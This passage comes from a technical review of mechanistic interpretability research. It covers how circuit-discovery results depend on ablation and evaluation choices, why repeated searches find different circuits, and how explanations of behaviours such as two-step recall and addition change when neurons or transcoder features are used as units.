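- Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score. With averages at specific positions, the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
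- Using values from corrupted prompts instead of averages generally lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position lowered it too, and some combinations gave scores below 0%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 93%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives the lower score for their circuit as well. Individual prompts varied widely around the average, so a circuit can match the model on average and still fail on many examples.

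Miller and colleagues also explained why zeros had worked better than corrupted values in Conmy and colleagues' test on two tiny transformers. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same on clean and corrupted prompts. Setting this edge to zero destroys the position information, but replacing it with its value on a corrupted prompt changes nothing, so the edge seems necessary only when the search uses zeros. Conmy and colleagues had searched with corrupted values but compared the result with a reference circuit that was correct for zeros. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

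Two circuits found with different ablations can therefore both be correct, because the ablations test different things. If the ablation replaces activations with zeros, the Mary-and-John circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. If it uses averages over similar sentences instead, the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

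### Several circuits that fit equally well

More prompts would reduce sampling noise, but they would not help if several circuits explained the same behaviour equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Both noise and non-identifiability can make repeated searches disagree, and Méloux and colleagues say that their 2026 measurements don't separate the two.

In an earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found non-identifiability in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. They could interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways that agreed with the neurons'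 activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A match was perfect if changing the neurons' values always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from added noise, so collecting more data could hardly settle which explanation is right.

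As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A search of the last layers of a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, found 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one edge. A task with four inputs is also easy to get right for the wrong reasons. But choosing the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation.

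In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They used optimisation to find a circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name the higher score on every prompt. The researchers then found 20 such circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them shrank as the number of circuits grew. One circuit needed only three edges, and the search could still find a good circuit with any one of those edges excluded.

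Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways of performing the task. They also argue that the alternatives are part of the model's normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. Their results support the second claim less well. Removing the first circuit left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. The second circuit evidently could not do the task with the rest of the model still running. The search had also optimised for completeness, which favours circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour. The experiment shows that many small parts of GPT-2 can do the task when the rest of the model is switched off, but not that the intact model uses them in parallel.

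### Circuits for rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different graphs from two searches mean that the model solves the two sets of prompts in different ways. The researchers changed how common the words in the prompts were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contains five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition, each time on a newly generated dataset, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

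The table shows how much the circuits overlap and how accurate they are on other conditions. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone predicts the target.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
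| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Frequency affected which edges ACDC chose, but much less than repeating the search did. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same frequency band. The circuits still worked almost equally well on one another's test prompts.

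In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The averages in the table don't show this difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, because the rare-word circuits had more edges and tended to include those of the common-word circuits. Even so, a common-word circuit alone would give a researcher a poorer account of how the model copies rare words.

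#### The transfer test and the shared core

The researchers also tested whether the edges that distinguish one band's circuit do anything specific to that band. They started with a core of edges that all five conditions shared, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

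A value near 1 means that the edges help everywhere, and a value near 0 means that they help only where the search found them. The values ranged from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band where the search found them and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point.

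It is not entirely clear which edges this test added. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition. But the gains are as large as the gap between the core and complete circuits, and the paper elsewhere attributes almost all of that gap to edges that most conditions share. If the test also added the shared edges, the high transfer is less surprising.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for the edges' own band. It was statistically significant with corrupted values but not with zeros or averages, so Bayat Makou and colleagues regard it as a product of the ablation. That conclusion seems too strong, because zeros reduced the larger models' circuits almost to chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear. With averages, the three largest models showed a bigger advantage, about 5 to 7 points, but it varied too much to be significant.

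The evidence for a shared core is clearer. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges that appeared in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. This pattern would make sense if the larger models have several routes for the same information. Each search would then keep some routes and drop others, so few edges would appear in every search, but most of the important ones would appear in a majority. The edges found in all five conditions still included most of the known copying mechanism, in which some heads record the preceding word and induction heads use that record to find what comes next.

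#### The positive control and the agreement task

A test that never detects different mechanisms would also give high transfer, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with mechanisms known to differ. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If a prompt began with one cue, the model had to copy an earlier word from the prompt, and if it began with the other, the model had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse.

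In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a complete separation between heads and MLP blocks. The control doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler difference in an ordinary language model, such as two mechanisms that use the same edges at different token positions. Like most automatic searches, ACDC does not distinguish between token positions.

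The researchers then repeated the main analysis with subject-verb agreement, again varying word frequency. For the three bands in which they could match word length, circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99, and Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. A core of edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger in this task, and the direction of easier transfer reversed in four of the five models. This fits the explanation that circuit size caused the asymmetry in the copying task.

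### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

When researchers test a circuit made of edges, they have to decide which unselected edges of its nodes to keep. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected outgoing edge.

Suppose a model's output score is 5. Head A contributes 3 directly and 1 through an MLP block M, and head B contributes the remaining 1 directly. A search returns a circuit with two edges, from A to M and from M to the output.

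| Edge | Contribution to the output | Selected | Kept at edge level | Kept at source level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to M, then M to output | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A to output | 3 | no | no | yes |
| B to output | 1 | no | no | no |

If ablated edges contribute nothing, the circuit scores 1 out of 5 at edge level and 4 out of 5 at source level. The source-level score includes the contribution of the direct edge from A, even though the search missed that edge.

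Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the strict core of the copying circuits. Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where its edge-level accuracy was about 12%. The researchers knew that this core was incomplete, so source-level scores for complete circuits may be less inflated. But the results show that source-level evaluation can make a circuit look nearly perfect when most of its important edges are missing. It can also give the same score to two circuits with the same nodes but different edges.

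Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form the researcher specified, so an edge-level test does not suit every circuit. If the researcher specified a circuit as a set of whole heads, they made no claim about particular edges, and there is no reason to ablate those edges separately.

### Keeping only what recurs

Since a single ACDC search can't distinguish stable edges from accidental ones, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches on different datasets and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. For models with a billion parameters or more, they recommend at least five. Parekh's consensus circuits use a similar vote across thresholds. Repeated searches can take a lot of compute, since finding the 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

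Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn the vote into a guarantee. They delete a random part of the dataset, run the search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the circuit only if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the searches. If each example has a probability $p$ of deletion, then with 99.9% confidence the decision to include the edge would stay the same after any $r$ changes to the dataset, where

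$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

A change means adding, removing or replacing one example. For their image models, the researchers used $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, which gives $r = 1$. Deleting more of the data gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the search with fewer examples. By reusing calculations, they kept the total computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

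In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had 58% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits for the Mary-and-John sentences and 75% fewer for the year-range task. Both kinds of circuit answered every prompt correctly, so the unstable edges weren't needed to get the right answer. They may still have had smaller effects, which wouldn't show up in accuracy that is already at 100%.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the dataset, so a different scoring formula or ablation could still produce another circuit. The guarantee also doesn't solve non-identifiability, because a search that always returns the same one of several equally good circuits would satisfy it.

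### One mechanism or several

The instability could mean that a circuit from one search is poor evidence about how the model works. Or it could mean only that many graphs describe the same mechanism, so the differences between them don't matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues make a good case for the second interpretation on their copying task, but other tasks give different results.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as Mary-and-John sentences with two or three people. For each pair of versions, they tested each circuit on the other version and checked whether it was about as faithful as that version's own circuit.

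| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Copying was the only task on which every circuit transferred, so Bayat Makou and colleagues may have chosen a particularly favourable case for their main study. Rai and colleagues also changed the form of the sentences, which is a larger change than using rarer words. They counted any shortfall beyond sampling noise as a failure, so some of the failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for naming the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that question and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. The circuits all contained the top 5% of edges,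 so differences in size can't explain why many transferred in only one direction.

The Jaccard index would not have reliably identified the failures. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

A search can also make the opposite mistake and return one graph for two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on a mixture of addition and object-in-box prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither task's own circuit worked on the other task, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, about as well as the separate circuits or better. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of those circuits. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore not evidence that the model handles every prompt in it the same way. Rai and colleagues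 suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before the search and finding a separate circuit for each group.

Successful transfer is limited evidence for a single mechanism, because the test compares only the circuits' answers. The 85 circuits in the XOR network also gave the same answers, yet many of them supported incompatible accounts of the steps in between. Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the model's internal states by replacing the residual stream at the last token with its value on a prompt from another frequency band. In all but the smallest model, the output almost always switched to the other prompt's target. But this worked best in the later layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so it reveals little about how the model computes it.

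Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different entities but make identical predictions. Two circuits could likewise be equally useful if they predict the same effect for every intervention a researcher cares about. The circuits in most of these studies have not been shown to meet that standard, because researchers tested them mainly by removing everything outside the circuit and checking the output.

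## The same behaviour traced with different units

Researchers usually describe a circuit's steps in words, for example that a model works out which state Dallas is in and then recalls that state's capital. If such an explanation is true, it should hold whether the graph's nodes are neurons or dictionary features. Several groups have traced the same few behaviours with different units, so their explanations can be compared, although most also used different models.

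### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A model could complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by using a memorised direct link between the two cities. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a CLT with 30 million features and found evidence of both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model Anthropic released in 2024. In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for the word "capital" to activate others that promote "Austin".

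To test this account, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activations to negative multiples of their original values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals in general, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that were not capitals. The researchers then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for places that are not US states could also change the answer, but some had to be activated more strongly.

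Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the question and traced neurons instead, scoring them with RelP. They excluded 12 neurons by hand and kept those whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely tokens, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories found in Haiku. Only two neurons represent Texas, one in layer 6 and one in layer 21. Suppressing them made the model name the capitals of other states.

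Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 questions of this kind. This fits the two-step account, since the model should still have the state available if the last step fails.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for drawing attribution graphs, also uses transcoders to trace this behaviour in an open model, Gemma 2 2B. The researchers found Texas features active on the word "Dallas". When they repeated the California swap, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7% and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30.3%.

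| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | CLT features | CLT features | MLP neurons |
| Nodes for the state | A group of Texas features | A group of Texas features | Two neurons |
| Intervention | Suppress Texas, activate California | Multiply Texas by −4 and California by 10, in layers 16 to 21 | Multiply the Texas neurons by one factor between −4 and 4 |
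| Top answer afterwards | Sacramento | Sacramento | Another state's capital |

So the claim that the answer depends on a representation of the state holds for features in two models and neurons in a third. These findings are not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues set out to reproduce the Haiku study and knew its categories when they chose 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions. The steering results are better evidence than the matching labels, because the outputs changed as expected from the labels, except in the "state" group, where no steering factor they tried changed the top answer.

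The interventions also test slightly different things. Multiplying a neuron's own activation can show that the neuron matters, but not that neurons for another state could take its place. None of these interventions measures how much of the answer comes through Texas rather than through the shortcut. That share could easily depend on the units, since a CLT can replace a chain of steps with one feature that writes directly to later layers.

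### What a supernode hides

The "Texas" node in the published diagram of Haiku is a supernode, a hand-made group of related features. Readers of attribution graphs mostly interpret supernodes rather than single features. These groups can be broad. In a graph about preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features that respond to the word itself with others that respond to the condition's symptoms or to any discussion of it.

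They describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications and say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a group to fit the results.

Grouping features makes explanations comparable across dictionaries. Suppose one dictionary has a single Texas feature, while a larger one has separate features for Texan cities, Texan politics and the word "Texas". The two graphs have no Texas node in common, but if a researcher groups the three features, both diagrams show Dallas leading to Texas and Texas leading to Austin. Grouping also hides the fact that the larger dictionary splits Texas into several features. It can hide a difference in the number of steps too, because a chain of Texas features in successive layers becomes one box, as does a single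 CLT feature that writes to all of those layers.

The labels in the Llama circuit also cover varied neurons. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'". The neuron for places in Texas could just as reasonably have gone into the Texas group. Moving it would leave the list of 23 neurons unchanged but would change which neurons the Texas experiment suppresses and how strongly Dallas appears to influence Texas.

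### Grouping by rule

An experienced researcher takes about two hours to interpret one graph by hand. A November 2025 preprint proposed automating the grouping, and a LessWrong post, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, describes that early version. Birardi and Paulo's June 2026 revision added causal tests.

For each graph, a language model writes four or five related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". A program records which word in each prompt activates a feature most, then applies fixed rules:

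- A feature that nearly always peaks on the same content word takes that word as its name.
- A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words such as "is" becomes a "say X" feature, where X is a nearby content word.
- A feature that is active across most of the prompt becomes a "related" feature, such as "(capital) related".
- Most other features take the name of the content word that activates them most.

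Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Extra prompts help identify a feature's role because its activity on a single prompt can mislead. On the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the other prompts, the same feature peaks on "is", "the" or "as", and the strongest peak comes just before "capital", so the program labels it "say capital".

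#### Thirteen groups or eight

Fixed rules make the grouping reproducible, but someone still has to choose the rules and the cutoff. The early version kept nodes that carried about 60% of the influence in the Dallas graph, which left 39 features in 13 supernodes. The revision sorted 458 features into eight supernodes. One early supernode contained seven features for the word "is" and had the second-largest influence, but the revision has no such group. Only a reader of the early diagram would have had to explain what "is" contributes to finding a capital.

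Birardi and Paulo also found that moving any of the four main cutoffs in their rules by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. But when they clustered the same measurements without the rules, the methods favoured between 8 and 13 clusters, which suggests that the four roles aren't the only natural way to divide the features.

The usual graph scores cannot show which grouping is better. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compared its groups with two kinds of geometric clustering and found almost identical replacement and completeness scores. Those scores depend on which nodes the researcher keeps, so they would not change if someone put every Texas feature in a group called "Dallas".

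#### Testing the groups by swapping states

Swapping one state's features for another's tests the group labels, because each swap amplifies only certain groups and wrong labels lead it to amplify the wrong features. In the swaps to "Austin" described earlier, the automatic and hand-made groups did about equally well. As a control, Birardi and Paulo kept the hand-picked features but shuffled their group labels. The swap then failed for all 49 other states, which shows that the grouping carries information beyond the list of features.

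A successful swap still does not show that a grouping is the only correct one. The automatic method amplified 96.5 features per swap on average, compared with only 4 for the hand-made groups. The feature numbers in the hand-made diagram also suggest that it came from a smaller dictionary, so the two may differ in more than their grouping.

The swaps between all 50 states are a broader test of the two-step account than the California example. With a fixed strength of amplification, these were the success rates over 2,450 ordered pairs:

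| Groups swapped | Target capital named |
| --- | --- |
| City only | 8.3% |
| Capital only | 19.8% |
| State only | 24.1% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |

The state features clearly influence the answer, and more than the city features do. But swapping only the state features failed for three pairs in four, so one successful example, such as Texas and California, makes these features look more reliable at determining the capital than they are. Part of the shortfall comes from using a fixed strength. When Birardi and Paulo searched for a better strength for each failed pair, the success rate with all three groups rose from 31.4% to 43.1%.

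Some failed swaps show that a label was wrong or too vague. In prompts about who founded the company behind a product, the group labelled as Oculus's company promoted "Rift", the name of its headset, instead of "Palmer", the first name of its founder. A diagram with a box labelled "Kansas" would not have revealed that swapping in the Kansas features led the model to name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas but not its capital.

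### Addition as a lookup or a rotation

For addition, the explanation seems to change with the units. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found two parallel paths that together give 95. In the low-precision path, features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. In the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

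The researchers call the features in the middle of each path lookup table features, and conclude that the model has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in many places outside arithmetic problems. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does.

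A different account comes from researchers who looked at directions in the residual stream. In a joint review of circuit tracing by several research groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) cite evidence from Kantamneni and Tegmark that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometry. A helix records two things at once. Position along its axis gives a number's rough size, and the angle around the axis repeats at a fixed interval. If the angle repeats every ten numbers, it gives the last digit:

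$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi a}{10}$$

Each step from one number to the next is then a turn of 36 degrees. A number ending in 6 is at 216 degrees and one ending in 9 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of a number ending in 5. A network can combine the angles without a table, by using identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

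The two accounts overlap. Haiku's low-precision path corresponds to position along the helix's axis, and its last-digit path to the angle. A lookup feature for 6 and 9 could be a small region of the helix account, active only when one angle is near 216 degrees and the other near 324. Requiring a dictionary to describe each prompt with few features favours dividing a circle into such regions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in this way, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry.

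The number of prompts analysed also affects which structures an analysis can reveal. An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Researchers tend to find structures such as a helix by comparing many prompts. This explains only part of the difference, because the Haiku study also plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and still described the result as a lookup table.

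The accounts differ in more than their level of description, because a memorised table and a rotation are different ways of combining two digits, even if both start from numbers arranged on a helix. The *Polymer* experiment does not decide between them. It shows that the feature affects the last digit, but a transcoder feature that stood for one region of a rotation should also do this. Rotating the representation of the first number by 36 degrees would not decide between them either, because this would also have the effect of adding 1 in a lookup table that reads the angle.

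Better evidence would come from the neurons that combine the two numbers. Many of them should respond to particular pairs of digits if the model uses a table, while their responses should vary smoothly with the angles if it uses a rotation. The earlier experiment, in which zeroing 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B ruined its addition, locates an important part of the computation but does not show what each neuron responds to. The helix evidence must come from models other than Haiku, because only Anthropic can inspect Haiku's activations, so the two groups may have studied models that add differently.

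Olah's toy transcoder memorised a repeated input that the real block treated like any other, which is a reason to be careful with the word "memorised" here. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues are more cautious on this point than the Haiku study, although several people worked on both papers. They accept that a transcoder can match a model on every prompt without reflecting the overall structure of its representations.

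### Changing the units but not the model

Most of these comparisons change more than the units. The Haiku and Llama studies of two-step recall also differ in the model, the wording of the prompt, the scoring method and how the researchers chose nodes. If only one study had found a Texas step, it would be unclear which difference was responsible. Agreement is easier to interpret because the explanation held despite these differences, but it could also mean that both groups looked for the most obvious explanation.

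A controlled comparison would use one open model, one set of prompts and one output metric. Researchers would trace the behaviour with neurons, per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder, preferably using dictionaries trained from more than one seed. They would group the nodes by the same rules each time, without knowing which units were in use. Birardi and Paulo suggest that their method could work on neurons, whose roles may be clear enough on a few well-chosen prompts even if they respond to unrelated things elsewhere.

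The last step would be to write down what each explanation predicts for an intervention that uses none of the dictionaries. For example, the researchers could replace the residual stream at "Dallas" with its value at "Oakland", layer by layer, and check at what depth the answer changes. The pattern should differ depending on whether later layers keep adding to the Texas representation or an early feature writes the answer directly. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues write that their library opens up research into how similar the circuits from different decompositions of one model are.

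Parts of this comparison already exist. The study of the MIT software licence, described earlier, changed only the kind of transcoder, keeping the model and prompt fixed. The explanation changed from a general rule about verbs to memorised text.

Earlier researchers had used GPT-2's own components to trace how the model completes a range of years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traced the same behaviour with CLT features, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a number above 11. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the features formed a collection of partial rules. One is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones. Others promote large numbers whatever the starting year, which is often wrong but better than chance. Another promotes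 even numbers after an odd starting year, which seems useless for the task.

Goodfire's researchers noted that this view differs somewhat from the earlier circuit, mainly because some features respond only to a narrow range of years. They think this probably comes from how sparse transcoders learn to represent a computation, and suggest that looking at graphs for many starting years together might reveal a more general mechanism. If they are right, GPT-2 appears to rely on many small rules partly because of the dictionary used to trace it, and the same may be true of the lookup table in Haiku.
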